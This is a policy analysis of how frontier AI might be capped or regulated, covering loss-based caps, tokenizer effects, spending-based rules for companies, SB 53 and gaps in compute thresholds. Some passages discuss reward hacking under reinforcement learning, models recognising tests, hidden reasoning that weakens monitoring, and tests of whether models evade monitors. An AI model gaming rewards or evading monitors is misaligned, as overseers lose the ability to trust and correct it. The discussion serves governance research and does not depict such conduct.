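Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve. He thinks loss tracks capability much better than training compute does, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, the first being that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

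OpenAI's models illustrate this. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 and oaoage's Japanese report *Anthropic の研究* (2026) both give these figures from Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

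GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, as one would expect if OpenAI built both on the same pre-trained model. Yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher, a larger gap than the 9.5 points between Anthropic's Fable 5 of June 2026 and its later Fable 5.2. Some of the gain comes from o1's longer reasoning, which uses inference compute that a limit on loss also fails to count. A cap that forbade losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

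Pre-training loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, and almost no customer uses a model in that state. The naval treaties' standard displacement similarly measured ships without fuel.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would escape the cap. He took 19 reasoning models with public parameters, all released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts each model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

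On these figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies' private models. The estimate also describes a period without a cap. Developers who could no longer improve pre-training would move staff and chips to reinforcement learning, so progress could continue at more than 52% of the old pace. Halving the pace would still be substantial, and Ivanov suggests it might even be the right amount of slowing.

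Kaplan thinks this shift would weaken the limit and make AI more dangerous. Developers would apply very intensive reinforcement learning to small, cheap pre-trained models. They might also move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, the reverse of the relabelling that separate compute caps encourage.

He regards intensive reinforcement learning as the riskier method because a model learns whatever the grader rewards. Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks, and a scoring flaw in even one can teach a model to pursue points instead of doing the work. As evidence for preferring stronger pre-training, he cites four models that went through the same later training. On an automated audit in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest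 pre-training, scored 2.67.

This is thin evidence for the claim about caps. The four models show what happened as pre-training grew stronger, but a cap would hold pre-training fixed and increase reinforcement learning, and the comparison does not test that. Kaplan also concedes that Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was in a test, which may partly explain its good score. Stronger pre-training also lets models do more without visible reasoning, which worries OpenAI. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can become stronger too. Neither company has published a comparison that would settle which danger is greater.

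The cap would have another drawback even if developers did not switch methods. As Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, a cap on finished models would let companies spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, then apply all those discoveries at once when the limit rose.

### Reporting a worse loss

This cap would give developers a reason to make their models score worse at predicting text. Kaplan lists several ways to raise the measured loss (the model's prediction error) without harming the finished product. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of the model's adjustments, near the end of pre-training. It could also add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from the model's usual input. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by raising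 it. To lower a broad capability score, a developer would usually have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Even a crude trick can raise the measured loss substantially. Suppose one token in every thousand of the test text is a rare symbol, and the developer trains the model to give that symbol a probability of 10^-30. Each occurrence then adds a loss of 69, which raises the average over a thousand tokens by 0.069. A model with a true loss of 0.69, inside the range that worries Pachocki, would have a measured loss of about 0.76. The developer could later train the model to predict the symbol normally again. An inspector who looked at the losses on individual tokens would notice this trick, but the methods on Kaplan's list would be harder to detect.

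Manheim considers loss harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily make a model predict worse on purpose on a known test. Keeping the test text secret from developers would therefore help.

### Comparing models from different laboratories

Manheim's main objection is that a cap set per token would treat equally good models differently depending on their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Each company has its own, and Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would have a lower average error per token and look closer to the limit than equally good models from OpenAI.

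Measuring per byte, the unit in which computers store text, solves this. Suppose three models predict the same 1,000-byte file.

| Model | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.200 |
| B | 400 | 0.50 | 200 | 0.200 |
| C | 500 | 0.45 | 225 | 0.225 |

A and B predict the file equally well, and C predicts it worst, although C has the lowest loss per token. A cap that forbade losses below 0.70 per token would stop B and C but allow A. A cap that forbade losses below 0.21 per byte would correctly stop A and B, the better predictors, and allow C. The total loss does not depend on how a model splits the file, because it measures the probability the model gave to the whole text. It also determines the size of the compressed file, which is about 36 bytes for A and B and 41 for C. Counting per character works equally well, as long as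 every laboratory does so.

Defenders of the proposal told Manheim that such an adjustment would be easy. Ivanov's study supports them, since it used a measure of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer. Manheim still objects that a company seeking a fair common rule should not leave its rivals to point out why the rule needs adjusting.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's published curve. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.86 in the old units. The apparent standstill after GPT-4 would then hide a real improvement. The tokenizer change would not affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o1 if they share a tokenizer.

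Losses in the same units still can't be compared if they were measured on different texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, which is why Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. The gap is not evidence that either model is better, and oaoage reports that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Private code is useful because rivals cannot have trained on it, but a company that chooses its own test text could pick one that its models predict badly.

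An outside body could test models on fresh text that it wrote or collected and kept secret, although no verifier has this role yet. Ivanov's work suggests that the results would not depend heavily on the choice of text. He used nine sets of text in three categories (web pages, code and other material), all newer than the models' training data. Results were closely related across the three categories, although individual sets agreed less well. Ivanov could run the models himself because they were public, but the leading companies do not release their pre-trained models. The outside body would need access to each one before reinforcement learning began, and would have to confirm that the model it tested was the one the company went on to develop.

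### What the second measurement would have to be

Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" leaves room for a rule without these gaps but leaves the other measurements unspecified. To be useful, an added measurement would have to reflect gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and developers would have to lose something by making their models score worse on it.

A limit on reinforcement learning compute would be fairly easy to check, but better methods would get around it, as they do with any compute threshold. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting the compute a company spends on anything that improves AI capabilities. They would count doubtful cases, so that companies gain little by renaming an activity. Unlike a cap on loss, this would slow the search for better training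 methods, but it cannot show whether a particular model has become too capable to monitor.

Tests of the finished model at its strongest setting would meet both requirements. Suppose the rule forbade any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 140. It would allow GPT-4o, block o1 and o3 because of their scores, and block GPT-4.5 because of its loss. GPT-4.5 scored only 137, but the justification for blocking it would be that the same pre-trained model could become much more capable with o3's kind of training.

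Because that argument is about a model's potential, low loss may work better as a trigger for evaluation than as a cap. If low loss only required a developer to admit evaluators before starting reinforcement learning, manipulating it would spare the developer some inconvenience but wouldn't let it build a forbidden model. The cap itself would depend on what the finished model can do. Kaplan's proposal is similar. He would keep loss as an early warning and add general capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved.

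The evasion test fits Pachocki's purpose best, because the limits are meant to last until monitoring works. A rule could, for example, require a company's monitors to catch 95 of every 100 violations that evaluators had prompted the new model to attempt. If the figure fell to 80, the company would have to stop, whatever the model's loss. This would give developers a definite condition for resuming. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. A catch rate would only partly meet that objection, since a model that can detect the test may behave differently in it.

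The measurements would have to happen when a company first uses a model internally. In November, Anthropic was already using its best unreleased model, which scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could test such models before release.

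## The case for regulating the developer instead of the model

Compute, test results and prediction error are all measurements of a model, so a developer can change any of them by building its models differently. Some critics of compute thresholds conclude that the law should single out companies instead. A company that moves from pre-training to reinforcement learning produces a different kind of model but still has much the same budget.

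### Why sceptics expect lines on models to fail

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. On a public leaderboard, small models were increasingly beating much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker attributed these gains to cleaner data and better training methods. She also noted that none of the laws had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 as a threshold over any other number.

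The leaderboard is better evidence about size than about compute, since a model with 8 billion parameters uses as many operations as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as much text. Patel and Han's later experiments, in which better data helped as much as 12 times more compute, support Hooker's view more strongly. Hooker still recommends measuring models, using a threshold that automatically stays at a fixed percentile of each year's models and an index that combines several measures.

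Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, wanted to drop compute as a trigger altogether. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in April 2024, argues that developers already try to use less compute because it costs money, and that a compute threshold gives them another reason to. Companies do not generally try to become smaller, so staying under a threshold based on company size would conflict with their ambitions.

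Ball also saw no good way to update the compute threshold. If legislators leave it alone, it covers more of the industry every year as compute gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. If legislators raise it, they miss small models that match the best large ones of a year or two earlier.

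Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* also raised the concern that developers would learn to split one training run across several data centres. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations split evenly across four sites uses only 3 × 10^25 at each, so a rule requiring data centres to identify customers who use more than 10^26 would miss it. Splitting the run defeats only the data centres' check, because the developer's total is unchanged. Ball thought the most extreme version, training across millions of home computers, was unlikely. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would hardly risk lying to the government about it.

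Reasoning models are the more serious problem, because developers can use them to stay under a threshold without hiding anything. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when capability came mainly from larger pre-training runs, regulators could see who was buying chips and energy and roughly predict how capable the resulting models would be. OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024, the same month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan later judged that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, which beat many leading models at mathematics and coding.

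They also described dangers that no measurement of a single model would reveal. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model. A company could use a model above the threshold to discover a better architecture, then train a stronger model that falls below the threshold. A capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens could work with a weaker model that has it.

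### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose attaching duties to the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the wording only as an illustration. Legislators could change the sum, count only spending on compute, or combine the two. Legislators could also cover any company that has a model above 10^26 operations, and apply the duties to everything the company does.

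A company's research budget changes less than its training methods do. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion a year on research, including $140 million on a pre-training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. It then learns to get the same result with a quarter of the compute, and spends the $105 million it saves on examples written by experts. Its next model takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the American thresholds, but the sample clause still covers the company because it still spends $1.5 billion.

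An annual total also avoids arguments about which costs belong to which model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training the model's teacher. A company-wide total would include the costs of the teacher, failed runs and synthetic data, regardless of which model they were for.

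Regulating the developer also allows for broader duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company might report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in models it is training, storing or using, and report important decisions in between. Regulators would then not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The law could also cover risks that are not properties of any model, such as the theft of valuable algorithms or sabotage by an employee. Similarly, in banking, a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

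But a company test determines only who owes the duties. An agreement that forbids models above some level of ability would still need a way to measure models. Regulators would face the same problem in judging which decisions are important enough to report, although if they made a mistake there, they would miss one report and the company would still be subject to the law.

### Revenue tests and lists of names

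California's SB 53 combines a company test with a compute threshold. Its $500 million revenue test includes affiliates. The text on AGORA defines these as anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with $20 million in sales therefore counts as large if its parent company earns $10 billion. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), to meet opponents' concerns, legislators raised the figure from $100 million and removed models below the compute threshold.

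Because the full duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, the revenue test can only reduce the law's coverage. It does not stop a rich company from moving to methods that use less compute. The reporting duties also apply model by model. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, so SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for any of those, however high its revenue.

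Developers that meet only the compute test have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but need not publish a safety framework or summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A laboratory that had raised $4 billion and sold nothing would be in this group even if it had the most capable model in the world. A spending test set at $1 billion would cover the laboratory as soon as it spent that much in one year.

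The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, names the companies it covers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board. President Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) both describe it as voluntary. In December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

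A company cannot get off a list of names by changing its training method. But the list includes no Chinese developer, and a company founded next year would not be on it either. The list needs a rule about successors even for the companies already on it, since Reuters lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place. A proposal in Lawfare, a legal policy publication, would go beyond the Accord by creating a self-regulatory body whose rules legally bind all frontier developers. Congress would then have to define a frontier developer, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

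### The California expert report

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, the cost of building a model, the model's properties, and its impact. It recommends choosing among them according to the purpose of the law. Staff numbers or revenue suit a law meant to spare start-ups, test results suit one meant to prevent misuse, and user numbers suit one concerned with widespread disruption.

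Legislators should also ask when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. An earlier New York law on AI let companies decide whether it applied to them, and widespread "null compliance" followed. A spending test would have the same weakness if regulators could not inspect the accounts of companies that claimed to be below the threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues consider generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". They argue that such thresholds can miss small companies that build influential models, as DeepSeek did, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by staff numbers. The thresholds can also catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A company like DeepSeek is a problem both for revenue thresholds and for Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which counts only spending on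 AI research. The objection about other industries applies much more to revenue, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and a $10 million AI team would be far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold.

The California group would not use compute alone either, but accepts it as an easy first filter. It finds user numbers promising, and the EU already treats them as one ground for designating a model. A company would rarely turn customers away to avoid a rule, and changing how it trains a model does not change the number of users. However, the developer of an open model may not know how many users it has, and a model that a company uses only internally has no customers. Transformer adds that user numbers track performance less well than compute does and are available only after release, too late for early warning. Heim and Koessler called for more research on combining user numbers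 with compute.

### Where effort would move

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause refers to "an individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates. Read literally, it would let a company escape regulation by dividing a $2.4 billion research budget among three subsidiaries, each spending $800 million. They reply that courts already know how to deal with such schemes. In some cases a court can hold owners responsible for what their company does (known as "piercing the veil"), and banking law has tests for common control. The scheme would also be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

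Adding SB 53's definition of affiliates would be simpler than relying on the courts, but SB 53 itself applies that definition only to revenue. Its compute test applies to the "person" who trains the model, so two sister companies might split the training between them and both stay below the threshold. Casper and colleagues would prevent this by defining a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership.

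Using contractors is a less effective way to avoid the threshold, because their fees appear in the developer's accounts. A developer may not know how many operations a supplier used to produce its training data, but it knows what it paid. Non-cash payments are harder to count. A cloud company with a 30% stake in a laboratory might supply chips worth $600 million a year in return for more shares, while the laboratory spends $700 million in cash. If the stake does not give the cloud company control, the affiliate rule does not apply, and the laboratory appears to spend less than $1 billion.

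A developer's measured spending also depends on the accounting method. If it buys $4 billion of chips and uses them for five years, its spending could count as $4 billion in the first year or $800 million in each of the five. Drafters could instead count the market rent of the chips every developer uses, whether it rents them, owns them or receives them in exchange for shares.

Open-weight releases, which let anyone download a model's parameters, create a larger gap. Casper and colleagues would generally not count free resources from other developers, because their costs are often impossible to trace. They would still count a developer's own recent releases, perhaps those from the previous six months, so that it could not publish a half-finished model and then treat it as free. But another company could download the model, spend $50 million on reinforcement learning and produce something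 dangerous while staying far below the spending threshold. The original developer would have duties but could not recall the copies.

A foreign developer might not give regulators its accounts. A government can demand them as a condition of selling in its market, which works if the developer wants customers there but not if it publishes its model for anyone to download.

Even with perfect accounts, regulating developers would miss cheap models behind the frontier. If algorithms keep becoming 16 times as efficient every three years, a result that takes $1 billion of compute today will take about $63 million in three years, before any fall in chip prices. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of frontier models. California's legislature similarly stated in SB 53 that smaller companies'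 models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law might also cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, though they urge caution. That would close part of the gap, but only if someone tested the models of companies below the spending threshold.

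## How much capability escapes a compute count

A compute threshold becomes less effective the more a developer can improve a model without raising the count. Researchers usually express these improvements as the extra training compute that would produce the same gain. If a method lets a model match one trained with ten times as many operations, it counts as a tenfold gain, and a model just below 10^26 FLOP can perform like one at 10^27.

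### Longer reasoning by finished models

No compute threshold so far counts inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them addresses it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that this omission could undermine the thresholds, because users can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. Few businesses could pay for that on every task, but someone who needs help with only a handful of tasks, such as obtaining a chemical weapon, might be able to.

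The tradeoff in this example is close to one estimated in 2023, before reasoning models existed, by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. By their estimate, a developer could make up for about one order of magnitude less training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the argument against newer models. He wrote the analysis as a fellow with the MIRI team, whose proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would fail if long reasoning could fully replace training. He used published results from the testing company Artificial Analysis on four benchmarks: science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), a broad expert exam (Humanity's Last Exam) and reasoning over long documents. He grouped the runs by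 the model's training compute and the number of tokens it produced, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range. Computation probably increases by less than the token count, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, as scaling laws suggest, producing 14 times as many tokens takes less than five times as many operations.

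Ruiloba Portilla's measurements therefore roughly support the exchange rate in Ord's example, where a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute replaces three orders of magnitude of training compute, or about 1.33 orders for each order saved. But his data weaken Ord's argument because they show a limit to how much training compute inference can replace. In every half-year of releases he examined, scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. The substitutions he reports save about one order of magnitude of training compute, far short of the three in Ord's example. Ord had expected some of this, noting that current techniques often reach plateaus and that the most capable models would probably still be those with the most compute.

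Longer reasoning also helps more on some tasks than on others. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-120b with nine times as much compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools in conversation, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks. If dangerous tasks are also hard and long, longer reasoning will not easily make up for training a model with less compute. But this comparison covers only two models, each at a low and a high reasoning setting.

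The plateaus are also less certain than they look. Ruiloba Portilla had few runs in each group after dividing them by training compute, tokens and date, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. He compared different models, so the height of a plateau depends partly on which models happened to produce the most tokens. Scores also have to level off as they approach 100%, even if the model could have solved harder problems.

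He did not study repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and a checker keeps the best. That method suits tasks where a program can recognise success, such as breaking into a computer. On two of the four benchmarks, scores peaked at steadily higher token counts over time, so the plateau may be moving. Developers also have more capacity to run models for longer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

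Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, presents DeepSeek-R1 as a real example of a model escaping the thresholds through long reasoning. The model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below both the European and American thresholds, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This shows that a leading model could fall below the thresholds, but the comparison with o1 doesn't show how much long reasoning contributed, because o1 also reasons at length.

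### Models that train their successors

Ord's other argument is that a plateau in what one model can gain by reasoning for longer does not limit a series of models in which each learns from the long reasoning of the one before. A developer lets a model work at length on many problems, keeps the good answers, and trains a new model to produce answers of that quality immediately. The new model then reasons at length from a higher starting point, and the developer repeats the process.

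AlphaGo Zero learned Go in this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, running its own network thousands of times per move to search ahead, and then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 40 days and 29 million games, or roughly 1,160 rounds, it had an estimated rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. With the search switched off, the final network still reached 3,055, the level of a professional player. Training had therefore built into the network much of the ability that once required extra inference.

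Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, which makes good play easy to recognise. Mathematics and programming are similar, but most other work is not. Ord warns that with language models the process might stall after a few rounds, need a larger model each time or take years of engineering. As of October 2025, he knew of no laboratory that had made it work. OpenAI reportedly used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, which would be a single round.

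Ruiloba Portilla found that generating such data is becoming cheaper. Developers have been choosing models that are smaller, and so cost less to run, than the size that would make the best use of their training compute. Relative to that size, models shrank by about 42% a year. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year, but that figure is unstable. A weighted average gives a factor of 27 without one group of results and 32,000 with it. His data cannot show whether any company has combined the pieces, so they give little reason to accept or dismiss Ord's second argument.

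A compute count could miss much of this process even if it included synthetic data. Suppose a state with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP adopted the European Commission's rule, which counts the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. A developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses 2 × 10^25 to generate data with it, and then trains a fresh model on that data with another 5 × 10^25. The second model's count is 7 × 10^25. After four such rounds, the developer has used 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but no model has a count above 7 × 10^25. If the developer had kept training the original model instead, its count would have passed 10^26 during the first round.

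Drafters could prevent this reset by having each model inherit the compute count of the model that generated its private training data. Every later model in the series would then be above the threshold, but the count would still not show whether those models had improved a great deal or very little.

### Computation that standard counts leave out

In 2025 Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind described how the usual compute count, which adds pre-training to post-training, leaves out other computation that makes models more capable. Their largest example is distillation. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A rule that counted only the student's training would have missed the teacher's, which was about 97% of the combined total. By then leading developers were also using distillation, as Meta did when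 it trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one.

Synthetic data can also account for a substantial part of the total. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, which Epoch AI calls an unusually high share. Microsoft generated the data with GPT-4o, which itself took compute to train. Developers also use models to filter data and build practice environments. For the Chinese model Kimi K2, developers used other models to generate the tools, tasks and grading standards.

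Reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, are another omission. A developer may need millions of sample answers to build one, and OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI gives no figure for reward models' share of compute. The EU's wording covers methods "intended to enhance" a model's capabilities and so could include reward models, but the American laws do not mention them.

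Even a total that included all this computation would count every operation equally, though some add far more capability than others. The table shows how much reinforcement learning developers used to train three models. The figures for o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, come from Epoch AI, and those for xAI's Grok 4 come from Ord.

| Model | Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Effect |
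|---|---|---|
| o1 | Probably under 10% | From 48% to 77% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 20% | From 10% to 71% on AIME 2024 |
| Grok 4 | Roughly equal | No significant improvement, in Ord's view |

Grok 4, from July 2025, had the largest post-training share of training compute of any model in these accounts. Its developer reportedly used about 10^26 FLOP for post-training, so a rule that counted only pre-training would have missed half the total. Epoch AI expected this shift because compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months. Developers could not sustain that rate for long because they would soon run out of chips.

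Ruiloba Portilla cites estimates that reasoning models matched ordinary models with ten times their training compute on science and mathematics tests. If o1's extra training was under a tenth of its pre-training, including it would raise the compute count by less than 10%, for a gain equivalent to perhaps 900% more training compute. Some of that gain comes from o1's longer answers, and Epoch AI is only guessing that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. By contrast, Grok 4's count doubled with little apparent benefit. Giving each operation of reinforcement learning a hundred times the weight of one in pre-training would be roughly right for o1 but would greatly overstate Grok 4's gain.

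Anthropic's models also improved without better pre-training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Overall AI progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models may explain part of the speedup, but they can't explain all of it because OpenAI did not release o1 until September 2024.

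### Better algorithms

The routes described so far involve computation that somebody could in principle count. Better algorithms and data instead let a developer do the same job with less computation, so even a complete count would miss their contribution.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. Any one benchmark is useful for only a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. They therefore combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in a single statistical model, which gives each AI model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, much as chess ratings do for players and puzzles. They compared the scores of leading models with estimates of their training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that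 of better software.

Other estimates differ widely. The law-journal article cited earlier used a rate equivalent to about 2.5 times a year. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the rate for matching existing models at up to 60 times a year. A commenter there considers this too high, partly because it rests on benchmark scores. The same commenter considers an older figure of three times a year too low because it leaves out distillation and post-training. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

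| Improvement per year | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The sixfold figure already includes much of the gain from the earlier routes. Ho and colleagues attribute to software any gain that training compute does not explain, which would include gains from reasoning training, distillation and longer answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts the first reasoning models as software progress, and describes the rate of progress in post-training as an open problem. Adding a separate tenfold gain for reasoning to the sixfold annual gain would therefore double-count some of the improvement.

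Epoch AI found that compute for training leading models grew four to five times a year between 2020 and 2024. If the sixfold rate is taken as the total software improvement a year over the same period, software supplied about 54% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ord thinks growth in training compute has since slowed, which would raise that share. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that algorithms account for 60% or 80% of all AI progress. By either estimate, even a perfect compute count would miss more than half of each year's improvement.

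A rate of efficiency improvement measured among leading models may not hold for much smaller ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. If this pattern is common, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would become outdated faster than a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

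### The Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess how much computation leading companies used. Then Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some at the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, quotes a further statement that many used "considerably less" and reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Counting post-training more fully would therefore not bring these models above the American threshold.

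In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are exceptions that exceeded 10^26, and that Fable 5 may have taken about 3 × 10^26. Nesov estimates that with methods introduced since then, the same model would take about 10^26.

Under SB 53, a person becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to National Law Review. A company with one such model must therefore publish a safety framework, even if its reports on individual models cover few of its products. A company whose models all fall below the threshold has no duties under the law, however capable they are.

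Companies slightly behind the frontier benefit most from this. If a leading model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a rival could match it a year later with 5 × 10^25 at the sixfold rate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

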